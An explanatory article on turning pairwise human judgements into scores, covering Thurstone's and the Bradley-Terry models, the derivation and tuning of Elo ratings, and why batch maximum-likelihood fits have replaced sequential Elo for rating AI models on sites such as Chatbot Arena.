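# Elo ratings from pairwise human judgements, and how many comparisons they need

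## What does it mean to score items by comparing them in pairs?

In pairwise comparison, a judge looks at two items at a time and says which has more of some quality, such as which wine is sweeter, which essay is better or which of two online comments is more toxic. A statistical procedure then turns many such answers into one score per item. Psychologists and mathematicians worked out the method in the 1920s. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses ranging from journal citations and wine tasting to educational assessment and the development of large language models. The best-known version is the Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed to rate chess players. It adjusts both players' scores after each game.

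### What one comparison leaves out

Suppose a researcher wants to know how toxic each of 1,000 forum comments is. If people label each comment as toxic or not, or rate it from 0 to 100, their answers depend partly on their different standards. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) models each judge as having a personal threshold, a level of perceived toxicity above which that judge calls a comment toxic. Two judges can therefore perceive a comment identically and still label it differently. Asking which of two comments is more toxic removes the threshold from the task, because each comment serves as the reference point for the other. Judges who differ greatly in how easily they are offended may well agree that a threat is worse than a sneer.

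A single judge's scores can also drift. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, quotes two food researchers who compared the numerical scale to a "rubber yardstick". They had repeatedly seen a wide gap between two samples' average scores shrink when a third, better sample was added.

A comparison gives less information than a pair of ratings. If a judge says that comment A is more toxic than comment B, we don't learn whether both are vile or both nearly harmless, or how large the gap between them is. The answer has only two possible values, whereas a rating from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred. Anyone can also turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is larger, which might suggest that ratings are always better.

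Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that argument in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 participants either to give numbers or to compare pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. When the task was to judge distances between cities, people who had given numbers got the order wrong 46% of the time, against 17% for people who compared directly. Their median time was also longer, at 305 seconds against 84. Comparing was faster and had a lower error rate in all seven tasks. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that people do not compare two things by first forming a number for each.

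The evidence for toxicity is weaker than those figures suggest. The two tasks most like it, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results, had no right answer, so "error" meant disagreement. The gaps were also modest, at 29% against 31% for taglines and 22% against 27% for search results. Each comparison also carries less information than a numerical rating, and Shah and colleagues recommend comparing only where its error is low enough to make up for that.

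### A hidden score behind noisy answers

Pooling many answers shows how strongly two items differ, which a single answer cannot. The psychologist Louis Thurstone explained how in his 1927 study *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. The more the judges agree on which item ranks higher, the wider the gap between the two. If 90% of judges say that crime A is worse than crime B, while only 55% say that B is worse than crime C, then A and B must lie further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C do.

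Thurstone set out a simple mental model behind this the same year in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Each item has a hidden score, and a judge's perception of the item varies around that score from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve. A judge comparing two items perceives each with some noise and reports whichever seems larger. The noise rarely reverses the order when the hidden scores are far apart, but often does when they are close. The chance that A is chosen over B therefore depends on the difference between their hidden scores relative to the size of the noise.

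Thurstone used this method to scale 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide. He gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs and told them to pick the worse offence in each, even if they had to guess. He computed a scale from the shares of votes, then checked whether the scale reproduced those shares. Seduction, for example, scored 2.27 and forgery 1.56, a gap of 0.71. The combined noise in the two perceptions was about 0.75, so the gap was 0.94 times the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, 83% of students should call seduction the worse offence, and 82% did. Other pairs fitted less well, with occasional misses of 8 or 9 percentage points.

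Two features of the study apply to any later use of the method. First, Thurstone's theory described one person judging the same pair many times, but his data came from many people judging each pair once. He called this a weak point because he had to assume that opinions in the group clustered around a common average. Second, the relative scores of two items depend on how each compares with other items, as well as on how they compare with each other. When students compared homicide and rape directly, 56% rated homicide as more serious, yet rape came out at the top of the scale because of how the two compared with the other 17 offences. Thurstone allowed that the reversal might be due to unreliable data.

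The mathematician Ernst Zermelo reached a similar idea at almost the same time through chess. His paper, which some authors date to 1928 and others to 1929, dealt with tournaments in which the players do not all meet equally often, so counting wins is unfair. Zermelo gave each player an unknown strength, expressed the chance of each result in terms of those strengths, and looked for the strengths that made the full set of results most probable, which statisticians now call a maximum-likelihood fit. According to the statistician Mark Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the work lay outside the mainstream for decades, and even Elo, whose system rests on the same model, may not have known of it.

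Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at Zermelo's formula in 1952, and the model is now called the Bradley-Terry model. They worked on taste testing, where no instrument measures taste and tasters tire after a few samples. One of their examples compared roast pork from hogs on three diets.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The model gives every item a positive number, its worth, and sets the chance of winning a comparison equal to the item's share of the two worths combined:

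P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

Here "beats" means that the judge picks A as having more of the quality. If comment A has a worth of 3 and comment B a worth of 1, judges should pick A as the more toxic in 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of comparisons. It is usually more convenient to work with the natural logarithm of the worth, which is the score, s. The same formula then reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

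In the example the scores are 1.10 and 0, and the answer is again 75%. This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Thurstone's model uses a bell-curve formula instead, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar results in practice. The Elo system uses the logistic version, with the scores scaled to larger units.

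The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has judged, because odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, then A should beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. This is an assumption about judges, and it can fail. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982), drawing on long experience with food and consumer tests, reports that the model usually fitted well. When it did not, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed the judges. A comment that is toxic in an unusual way, such as one containing a slur that only some readers recognise, could cause the same problem.

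### Scores without a natural zero

Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 5 to every comment's score leaves each predicted percentage unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two sets of scores. The analyst has to fix the scale by convention. Thurstone put zero at vagrancy, the offence his students judged least serious. Zermelo made the strengths in his chess example add up to 100. A common modern choice is to make the scores add up to zero.

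Under the modern convention, a score of zero therefore means "as toxic as the average of this collection", not "not toxic". Some comments would score above zero whether the collection held 1,000 polite comments or 1,000 threats. Deciding which comments to remove requires a cut-off from outside the comparisons, set for instance by having people label a few comments whose scores are known.

### The comparison graph

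Adding the same amount to every score is harmless, but adding it to only some scores changes the gaps between them and the rest. Whether the data can rule out such a shift depends on which pairs the judges compared. The comparison graph has one point for each item and a link between any two items that a judge has compared. The graph is connected if a path of links leads from every item to every other.

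Suppose one team compares comments 1 to 500 with each other, another team does the same with comments 501 to 1,000, and nobody compares a comment from one half with a comment from the other. The graph of comparisons then has two disconnected pieces. An analyst could add 5 to every score in just one half without changing the probability of any recorded answer. The two halves therefore have no common scale, however many comparisons each team makes.

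A connected graph does not need a link between every pair. Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons, in which nobody compared version 3 with version 4. Both were compared with versions 1 and 2, though, and the fitted worths of versions 1 to 4 were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Version 3 should therefore beat version 4 in 0.229 / (0.229 + 0.143), or about 62%, of comparisons.

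A maximum-likelihood fit needs more than a connected set of comparisons. If one comment wins all its comparisons, raising its score always makes the results more probable, so its best-fitting score is infinite. The exact requirement, which the mathematician Lester Ford stated in 1957, is that for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. A chain of 999 comparisons connects 1,000 comments, but with only one answer per link it cannot satisfy Ford's condition, because splitting the chain at any link leaves one group with no wins over the other. Glickman points out that a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumed spread of plausible scores, still produces an answer in such cases. But if two groups were never compared with each other, their relative position depends only on the starting assumption.

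### How many pairs there are

The safest way to get a well-connected graph is to compare every item with every other. Each of N items can be paired with N − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. That is 45 pairs for 10 items and 499,500 for 1,000 comments. At ten seconds per answer, judging each of those 499,500 pairs once would take almost 1,400 hours. Collecting several opinions on each pair multiplies the number of answers, and Thurstone needed roughly 45,000 to compare 19 offences.

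For large collections, it matters how fast the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of items, N. Linear growth is proportional to N, so doubling the items doubles the comparisons. Quadratic growth is proportional to N squared, so doubling the items quadruples the comparisons, as happens when every pair is compared. Log-linear growth is proportional to N ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. It falls between the two but is much closer to linear, and going from 1,000 items to 2,000 multiplies the comparisons by 2.2.

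| Items (N) | Linear: N | Log-linear: N ln N | Quadratic: N² | All pairs: N(N − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 23 | 100 | 45 |
| 100 | 100 | 461 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,908 | 1,000,000 | 499,500 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 92,103 | 100,000,000 | 49,995,000 |

These columns show how the number of comparisons grows with the size of the collection, but not how many a task needs, because each rate has a multiplier that depends on the task. For example, a linear rule of 20N comparisons would require more than N ln N for any collection smaller than about 485 million items. The difference between the rates is easier to see in the number of comparisons per item, which is 2m/N for m total comparisons, since each comparison involves two items. Under linear growth, that number stays the same as the collection grows. With exactly N ln N comparisons, it is about 14 for 1,000 items and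 18 for 10,000. Comparing all pairs raises it to 999 and 9,999, respectively.

Researchers who use the method have long wanted to avoid comparing every pair. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, would choose the complete set in almost every application if cost didn't matter, but they add that most of its comparisons do little to improve the scores. Narimanzadeh and colleagues report that when pairs are chosen at random, the number of comparisons only needs to grow log-linearly with the number of items. By their account, 1,000 comments would need some multiple of 6,908 comparisons, while the complete set contains 499,500.

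## How does the Elo system turn judgements into scores?

The Elo system processes comparisons one at a time, moving points from the losing item to the winning one. It moves only a few points if the winner was already rated well above the loser, and many if the result was a surprise. The arithmetic is simple enough to do on a pocket calculator, which mattered to the chess officials who first used the system.

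### What chess needed

Arpad Elo (1903–1992) moved from Hungary to the United States as a boy and taught physics at Marquette University in Milwaukee. He was also a master-level chess player who, according to the World Chess Hall of Fame's *Arpad Elo*, won or shared the Wisconsin championship nine times. In 1959 the president of the US Chess Federation asked him to overhaul its rating system, which Kenneth Harkness had devised.

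For a short tournament, the Harkness system took the average rating of a player's opponents and added 50 points for each win beyond the number of losses. The player's new rating was the average of the last four of these figures. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, pointed out that a strong player could lose points with a perfect score. Suppose a player rated 2200 wins all five games against opponents who average 1800. The formula gives 1800 + 5 × 50 = 2050, which pulls the player's rating down. A player rated 1400 who loses all five games to opponents averaging 1900 gets 1900 − 5 × 50 = 1650, which pulls the rating up.

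In *1982 Badger Chess Interview with Arpad Elo* (Babcock, 1982), Elo explained that the fault lay in the Harkness formulas' implicit assumption that all of a player's possible performances were equally likely, whereas players usually perform close to their average. He started again from probability theory and assumed that performances follow a bell curve, much as Thurstone had assumed for perceptions. György Karoly and Roger Cook built a system on the same principles for chess players in New South Wales at almost the same time.

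The US federation adopted Elo's system in 1960, and FIDE, the World Chess Federation, followed in 1970. Elo told Babcock that until 1980 he did all of FIDE's calculations himself on a programmable desk calculator.

### From a gap in scores to an expected result

Before each comparison, the system predicts the result from the two current scores:

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

R(A) and R(B) are the current scores of items A and B. E(A) is the expected result for A, the share of its comparisons with B that A should win. Chess players call this the "expected score". The expected result for B is 1 − E(A). When the scores are equal, E(A) is 50%. It is 64% when A leads by 100 points, 76% when A leads by 200, and 91%, or odds of 10 to 1, when A leads by 400.

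The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. One logit, the unit of the natural-logarithm scale, equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. The two comments in the earlier example, with scores of 1.10 and 0, are therefore 191 Elo points apart, and judges should pick the first 75% of the time.

The numbers 10 and 400 come from chess tradition and a coincidence. American players already sorted themselves into classes 200 points wide, and Elo kept that width. He set it equal to the standard deviation of one player's performances, which measures how far they spread around the average. Under his bell-curve model, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has odds of about 3.17 to 1. This is close to the square root of 10, which is about 3.16, so a logistic curve on which the odds grow by a factor of 10 every 400 points gives almost the same predictions.

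The two curves differ only when the gap is large. FIDE's (2023) rating regulations still contain a table that follows the bell curve. It gives the stronger player 76% at a gap of 200 points, 92% at 400 and 99% at 700. The logistic formula gives 76%, 91% and 98%, so it predicts more upsets at large gaps. Most current Elo systems outside FIDE use the logistic formula.

### The update

Once the judge has answered, both scores change:

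R′(A) = R(A) + K × (S(A) − E(A))

R′(B) = R(B) + K × (S(B) − E(B))

R′ is the new score. S is the actual result, which is 1 for the item the judge picked, 0 for the other, and ½ for each if the judge called a tie. K, the K-factor, is the most points an item can gain or lose in one comparison. With K = 32, a common choice, an item that beats an equally rated one gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points.

Suppose A leads B by 200 points, so its expected result is 0.76. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.76), or about 8 points. If it loses, it drops 32 × 0.76, or about 24. The US chess federation once used a shortcut that needed no probability table. The winner gained 16 points, minus 4% of the rating gap for an expected win or plus 4% for an upset. With a 200-point gap, that also gives 16 − 8 = 8 points for the expected win and 16 + 8 = 24 for the upset.

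These unequal stakes move the scores towards a gap that matches the judges' answers. At a gap of 200 points, the favourite has to win about 3.2 comparisons for every loss to keep its score. The gap widens if judges prefer it more often than that and narrows if they prefer it less often.

The two items' results always add up to 1, and so do their expected results. One item therefore gains as many points as the other loses, and the total stays constant. If 1,000 comments all start at 1500, their average remains 1500 after any number of comparisons. The comparisons therefore cannot set the zero point of the scale, so the starting value sets it.

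When chess federations use different K-factors for different players, the total number of rating points can change. Under FIDE's rules, K is 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. If a newcomer beats an equally rated veteran whose K is 10, the newcomer gains 20 points and the veteran loses 5, so the total rises by 15. A researcher scoring a fixed collection of items can avoid this by using one K-factor throughout.

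### Where the K-factor comes from

The value of 32 comes from Elo's method for combining a player's old rating, based on N₀ games, with the results of a few new ones. Between fairly well-matched players, winning an extra 1% of games corresponds to about 8 rating points, so winning all the games instead of none would correspond to 800 points if the relationship were linear. If each new game gets a weight of 1/N₀, one extra win adds 800/N₀ points, which is the value of K. The US federation used 25 games for N₀, which gives K = 32. FIDE's value of 10 for its strongest players corresponds to 80 games.

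K sets how much earlier evidence the current score is assumed to represent. This suits a chess player with a long record but works badly for a new collection of items. A comment that nobody has judged starts at 1500 by convention, yet with K = 32 the update gives that score as much weight as if it summarised 25 comparisons.

### An example with three items

Suppose items A, B and C all start at 1500, with K = 32. A judge picks A over B, then A over C, then B over C.

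| Comparison | Expected result for the winner | Points moved | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1500.0 | 1500.0 | 1500.0 |
| A beats B | 0.500 | 16.0 | 1516.0 | 1484.0 | 1500.0 |
| A beats C | 0.523 | 15.3 | 1531.3 | 1484.0 | 1484.7 |
| B beats C | 0.499 | 16.0 | 1531.3 | 1500.0 | 1468.7 |

The scores end near 1531, 1500 and 1469, and they still add up to 4500. A gained slightly fewer points from its second win than from its first because it was the favourite by then.

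The scores change slightly if the same three answers arrive in a different order. Suppose B beats C first, then A beats B, then A beats C. B is at 1516 when it meets A, so its defeat is a small upset and it loses 16.7 points. C has already fallen to 1484 when it meets A, so it loses only 14.5 points in its second defeat. The final scores are 1531, 1499 and 1470. A difference of one point is harmless here, but the items have not changed, so at least one of the two sets of scores must be wrong.

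### Why the update works

Each Elo update is a small step of gradient ascent, a method for finding the maximum-likelihood scores. Gradient ascent starts from any set of scores and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that makes the recorded judgements more probable. An Elo update calculates that direction from a single comparison.

To see this, write s(A) and s(B) for the scores in logits and p for the predicted chance that A wins. Let S be 1 if A wins and 0 if B does. It is easier to work with the logarithm of the probability, which has its peak in the same place. For one comparison, the logarithm of the probability of what happened is:

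L = S × ln(p) + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)

This is just ln(p) if A won and ln(1 − p) if B won. The next step is to ask how fast L changes as s(A) rises. On the logistic curve, p itself rises at a rate of p(1 − p), so the chain rule of calculus gives:

dL/ds(A) = [S/p − (1 − S)/(1 − p)] × p(1 − p) = S(1 − p) − (1 − S)p = S − p

Everything cancels except the difference between the actual and the expected result. The rate for s(B) is the same with the sign reversed, because p depends only on the difference between the scores. Gradient ascent moves each score by a small multiple of its rate, called the step size:

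s′(A) = s(A) + step × (S − p)

s′(B) = s(B) − step × (S − p)

Multiplying both lines by 174 converts logits into points and gives the Elo update, where K is 174 times the step size. K = 32 corresponds to a step size of about 0.18 logits.

*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that the cancellation occurs only with the logistic curve. With a bell curve, an extra factor remains in the formula. It grows from about 1.6 for evenly matched items to 2.5 when one item should win 98% of the time, so a true gradient step would change the scores more after big upsets than Elo's rule does. Elo's original version used the simple update with the bell curve, so it only approximates gradient ascent. Elo did not derive his rule from the likelihood, and researchers spelled out the connection only decades later.

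An update that makes the latest judgement more probable can make earlier ones less probable. With a fixed K-factor, the scores therefore never settle, and each new comparison changes two of them. In *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) studied a version of the system that caps extreme scores, with results that follow the Bradley-Terry model. They proved that, after an initial period, each item's average score over many updates is close to its true score, provided that K is small enough and the comparison graph is well connected.

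### Ties

A tie counts as half a win for each side, as in chess tournaments. A tie between two items with equal scores changes neither score. If A leads B by 200 points, a tie is less than A's expected result, so A loses about 8 points to B.

When ties are possible, the expected result is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a tie. The Elo system does not distinguish between A winning 75% of the time and losing the rest, and A winning half the time and tying the other half, because the expected result is 0.75 in both cases.

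Szczecinski worked out how often ties must occur for the update to be an exact gradient step again. If E is the expected result for A, then A must win with probability E², tie with probability 2E(1 − E) and lose with probability (1 − E)². The same probabilities would arise if each comparison consisted of two independent rounds, A won each round with probability E, and a tie meant that each item won one round. Evenly matched items would then tie half the time.

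Few judges are likely to follow that pattern exactly. Szczecinski finds that the usual formula, after a change of scale, is still a reasonable approximation when evenly matched items tie less than half the time, as in most sports. It becomes less accurate when ties are more common. A researcher who expects judges to call most close pairs a tie can avoid the problem by not allowing ties, as Thurstone did when he told his students to guess.

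### Going through the answers more than once

If each item has only a few comparisons, a single pass through the data leaves the scores too close to where they started. By Szczecinski's formula, an item covers on average 63% of the distance from its starting score to its final level in about 4 × 174 / K comparisons. With K = 32 that is about 22 comparisons, close to the 25 in Elo's reasoning. Szczecinski's rule of thumb is to wait for two to three times that number, or about 43 to 65 comparisons per item, before treating the scores as settled.

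Many collections of judgements are smaller. With 1,000 comments and N ln N comparisons, each comment is compared about 14 times on average. By the same formula, the average comment would have covered slightly less than half the distance to its proper rating, so one that belongs at 1700 would have reached only about 1595. The ranking might already be fairly good, but the gaps between scores would be far too small, and the scores would understate how strongly the judges agreed.

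The simplest remedy is to go through the same judgements again, starting from the scores at the end of the previous pass. Suppose that judges compare A and B four times and pick A in three of them. The best-fitting odds in favour of A are 3 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of 191 points. After one pass with K = 32, the gap is only 48 points if A's loss came last and 63 if the loss came first. Further passes widen the gap until it fluctuates around 191.

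The judgements should be shuffled before each pass because the most recent ones have the most influence on the scores. The gap would settle at about 166 points if every pass ended with A's loss, and at about 216 if every pass began with it. Shuffling avoids a consistent bias in either direction, and averaging the scores over the later passes removes most of the remaining fluctuation.

Elo himself recommended something similar. When two unrated players met in a tournament, their game was of little use at first because neither had a rating to measure the other against. Elo suggested using these results in a second round of calculations, once both players had provisional ratings. For FIDE's first rating list, his colleague James Warren wrote a computer program that calculated a consistent set of ratings for everyone.

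Repeated passes extract more from the existing answers but add no new ones, so a gap of 191 points based on four judgements could easily be wrong by a hundred points or more. Repetition can also make the scores worse. In the example with three items, A won both its comparisons and C lost both. A second pass in the original order takes the scores to 1558, 1500 and 1442, and further passes would push A and C apart without limit, because A never loses and C never wins. This is the problem of infinite scores that Ford's condition rules out. The analyst then has to stop after a fixed number of passes or add a pull towards the average, as a Bayesian fit to all the data at once would do.

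### When the players are texts or images

Chess players improve with practice and decline with age, so Elo designed his update to make old results gradually count for less. With K = 32, a game loses nearly two-thirds of its influence on a player's rating after another 22 games. A forum comment doesn't change during a study, so its earliest judgement is as informative as its latest, and there is no reason to discount it.

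In *Measuring Human Assessed Complexity in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Reinhardt, Gerg and colleagues (2018) studied how complex 117 sonar images of the seabed looked to people who search such images for mines. Six experts saw random pairs and said which image was more complex, or that the two were about the same, which counted as a tie. The researchers noted that an image's complexity, unlike a player's talent, cannot change over time, so they calculated the scores 1,000 times, each time from the beginning, with the answers in a new random order, and took the average for each image.

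Restarting in this way removes the effect of order but, unlike continued passes, does not bring the scores closer to their final level. That was probably a minor concern for the sonar images, which averaged 99 comparisons each. With 10 comparisons per item, the average scores from 1,000 restarts would still be much too compressed. Reinhardt and colleagues also used the spread across the 1,000 runs as a confidence interval. The spread measures how much the order of the answers mattered, but not how much the scores would change if the experts judged the images again, which is usually the larger uncertainty.

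The noise also has a different source. In chess, it comes from the players, who have good and bad days. ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo* quotes Elo's comparison of rating a player to measuring a cork bobbing on rough water with a yardstick that sways on a rope. A text or an image doesn't change between comparisons, so if the same pair gets different answers, the variation comes from the judges, who may be tired, uncertain or applying different ideas of the quality in question.

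The sonar study found all of these differences. When experts judged some pairs a second time, one gave the same answers as before, a correlation of 1.00. Another's old and new answers were almost uncorrelated, at −0.1, and the researchers excluded that expert and one other. A third was consistent, at 0.86, but had a different notion of complexity from most of the group.

Judges may also favour whichever item appears on the left of the screen, much as chess favours the player with the white pieces. Sports versions of the Elo system often account for such an advantage by adding a fixed number of points to the favoured side's rating before calculating the expected result. With texts or images, it is easier to randomise which item appears on the left in each comparison.

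The size of an Elo point depends on how noisy the judges are. A gap of 200 points between two comments means that about 76% of judgements favour the higher one, whatever the reason for the other 24%. If careful judges pick comment A over comment B 91% of the time, the gap is 400 points. If the judges answered at random in a fifth of all comparisons, A would win only 83% of the time and the gap would shrink to about 270 points, even though the comments were the same. An Elo gap therefore measures how reliably a particular group of judges can tell two items apart, so 200 points in one study may not represent the same difference in toxicity as 200 points in another.

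## Should scores be updated one judgement at a time or fitted all at once?

Fitting the scores all at once is better if the items don't change and all the judgements are already in. A maximum-likelihood fit gives the same scores whatever order the judgements came in, and it doesn't require choosing a K-factor. The sequential Elo update makes sense when judgements keep arriving and the scores have to respond immediately, or when the items change.

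### Fitting all the judgements together

Each Elo update moves an item's score in proportion to the difference between its actual and expected result in one comparison. A maximum-likelihood fit finds the scores at which these differences sum to zero over each item's comparisons, so that every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If a comment won 9 of its 14 comparisons, its fitted probabilities of winning them add up to 9.

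Most statistics packages can find these scores by logistic regression. The analyst makes a table with one row per comparison and one column per item. The row for a comparison between A and B has 1 in A's column, −1 in B's and 0 in the others, plus a result of 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The regression, run without a constant term, gives each item a coefficient, which is its score in logits. Multiplying by 174 and adding a starting value such as 1,000 converts the scores to the Elo scale. For a tie, the analyst can enter the row twice at half weight, once as a win for each item.

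The software often uses Newton's method. It starts with all the scores at zero, measures how far each item's wins differ from the prediction, and uses the curvature of the log-likelihood to decide how far to move every score. In *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), a design for rating AI agents that operate computers, the method took five rounds to fit an example with 211 votes on five agents. If the data satisfy Ford's condition, the likelihood has a single peak, so the method cannot settle on a wrong answer. But the time per round grows with the cube of the number of items, so going from 1,000 items to 10,000 makes each round about 1,000 times slower.

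Zermelo's original method scales better. It works with worths instead of scores and updates one item at a time:

new w(A) = (A's wins) / (sum over opponents B of n(A,B) / (w(A) + w(B)))

Here n(A,B) is the number of times judges compared A with B. The formula comes from setting A's wins equal to its expected wins and solving for w(A). The old value of w(A) remains on the right-hand side, so the analyst must update every item's worth repeatedly until the worths stop changing.

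Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation into a faster version:

new w(A) = (sum over B of A's wins over B × w(B) / (w(A) + w(B))) / (sum over B of B's wins over A / (w(A) + w(B)))

Suppose again that A beats B in three comparisons out of four, so the ratio of their worths should be 3. If both start at 1, Zermelo's formula gives a ratio of 2.40 after one round, 2.87 after two and 2.98 after three. Newman's gives exactly 3 in the first round. Larger collections take more rounds with either formula. Newman proved that both formulas reach the same answer, and found his over 100 times faster in some cases. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025), which extends the idea to contests between more than two competitors, reports speed-ups of roughly 5 to 400 times. The time per round grows only with the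 number of comparisons.

### The trade-off in K

A larger K brings sequential scores to their final level sooner, since the time to cover 63% of the distance is 4 × 174 / K comparisons per item. It also makes them fluctuate more afterwards. Szczecinski gives an approximate formula for the fluctuations, where s is the 174 points in a logit:

lasting variance of each score = sK / 2

With K = 20, the scores settle after about 70 to 104 comparisons per item, by the earlier rule of thumb, and their predicted standard deviation is then 42 points (a variance of 1,740). Raising K to 60 reduces the number of comparisons to between 23 and 35 but raises the predicted standard deviation to 72 points (a variance of 5,220). In Szczecinski's simulations of 30 players, the measured variances were close to the first prediction and somewhat above the second, at 1,762 for an average K of 20 and 5,807 for a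 K of 60. Because the number of comparisons is proportional to 1/K and the standard deviation to the square root of K, halving the standard deviation takes four times as many comparisons.

These fluctuations make it hard to separate similar items. The error in the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of √(Ks), or 59 points for K = 20 and 102 for K = 60. Szczecinski suggests treating one player as better only if the gap is at least that large, a threshold that gives just 84% confidence. Noise also exaggerates the gaps. In the simulation, predictions were best when every gap was divided by about 1.45 for K = 60, but only 1.13 for K = 20. With K = 60, a favourite leading by 200 points would therefore win about 69% of the time, not the 76% that the Elo formula gives.

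Some systems lower K as an item gets more comparisons. In Kovuru and Jannu's design, K starts at 48, falls to 30 after 30 comparisons and then approaches 12. Scores therefore change quickly for new items and more slowly for established ones, though some fluctuation remains because K never reaches zero.

### The effect of order

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much the order of comparisons changes AI models' Elo scores. They simulated 1,000 results between two models and calculated the scores with the results in different orders. When the better model won 60% of the time, it scored clearly higher. When the models were almost equal, a single order could give the weaker one the higher score, especially with a high K. Averaging the scores over at least 100 orders largely solved this.

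Averaging scores over different orders cannot help if K is too small for the scores to reach their proper level. In another of their simulations, model A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. All three started at 1400, so under the Bradley-Terry model they should end near 1530, 1339 and 1332. With K = 16, the averages over 100 orders were 1526, 1341 and 1333. With K = 1, they were 1496, 1343 and 1361, which put C above B. At K = 1 an item needs about 700 comparisons to move 63% of the way to its proper score, so the scores had probably not reached that level in any of the 100 orders.

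In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) argue that shuffling the comparisons is inadequate even when done thousands of times. They twice ran Elo on 10,000 shuffles of 2,858 comparisons between 11 language models. Two of the models finished 13 or 14 points apart in both runs, but in opposite orders. With K = 25, the fluctuation in one pass is about 47 points, so the average of 10,000 independent passes should vary by only about half a point. The reversal therefore suggests that the procedure did something other than average the final scores.

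A batch fit avoids the problem because the order of the judgements does not affect the scores. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sequential update with a maximum-likelihood fit that also estimates how reliable each judge is. In simulations with unreliable judges, this method reduced the inconsistency of the scores to 30% of the level under sequential Elo.

*When Elo Lies* (2026) found a similar order effect in ratings based on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. A model's rating could change drastically with the order of its submissions, the choice of contests and the model's randomness. The paper recommends fixing the order and repeating the experiment. A fixed order makes the ratings easier to reproduce, but they still depend on that order.

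Researchers still use sequential Elo on data that would suit a batch fit. Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, had AI judges compare every pair of texts, then ran the Elo system over several shuffled orders, as Boubdir and colleagues advise. The "Elo" scores for image-editing models in *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) come from a maximum-likelihood fit instead. Scores labelled "Elo" may therefore come from either method.

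### Why Chatbot Arena changed its method

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. It opened in May 2023 with Elo ratings updated after each vote, and switched that December to a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes at once. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, explains the change in its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

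The ratings had varied considerably, and the group struggled to find a K that kept them stable while letting new models rise quickly. It settled on running the votes in 1,000 shuffled orders, which gave stable ratings, but the error bars it took from the same shuffles were too wide. The spread across shuffles depends largely on K and doesn't vanish as votes accumulate, whereas the real uncertainty keeps shrinking.

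LMSYS also saw two differences from chess. Chess players around the world need ratings that anyone can update without the full history of every game, but the website had all its votes in one place. Most AI models also stay the same, unlike chess players. But companies can alter the models they host without notice, so LMSYS began to rate dated versions separately where possible. Two versions of GPT-4 that had shared one rating then scored 1201 and 1152.

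The new method hardly changed the average ratings or the ranking, so the main gain was in the error bars. The site's code, which the blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces, still uses the same scale, with a 400-point gap equal to odds of 10 to 1 and a starting value of 1,000.

Daynauth and colleagues found some evidence against the switch. They calculated ratings from three-quarters of about 245,000 votes from the site and used them to predict how many comparisons each model would win in the remaining quarter. On a measure where 1 is perfect, sequential Elo scored 0.90 and the Bradley-Terry fit scored 0.82. They attribute the difference to the fit overrating models with lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But a converged fit reproduces each model's total wins in the votes it used, so the overrating may come from the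 treatment of ties or from differences between the two sets of votes.

On a smaller dataset in which all models had about the same number of comparisons, both methods scored 0.87. When most voters preferred A to B and B to C, the Bradley-Terry fit ranked the three in that order 77% of the time, compared with 68% for sequential Elo.

### Items that win every comparison

The infinite scores that Ford's condition rules out are easy to recognise in Newman's formula because an item's losses appear in the denominator. If an item has never lost, the first round divides by zero. This problem is common when each item has few comparisons. For example, a comment that beats a typical opponent 90% of the time has a 23% chance of winning all its 14 comparisons.

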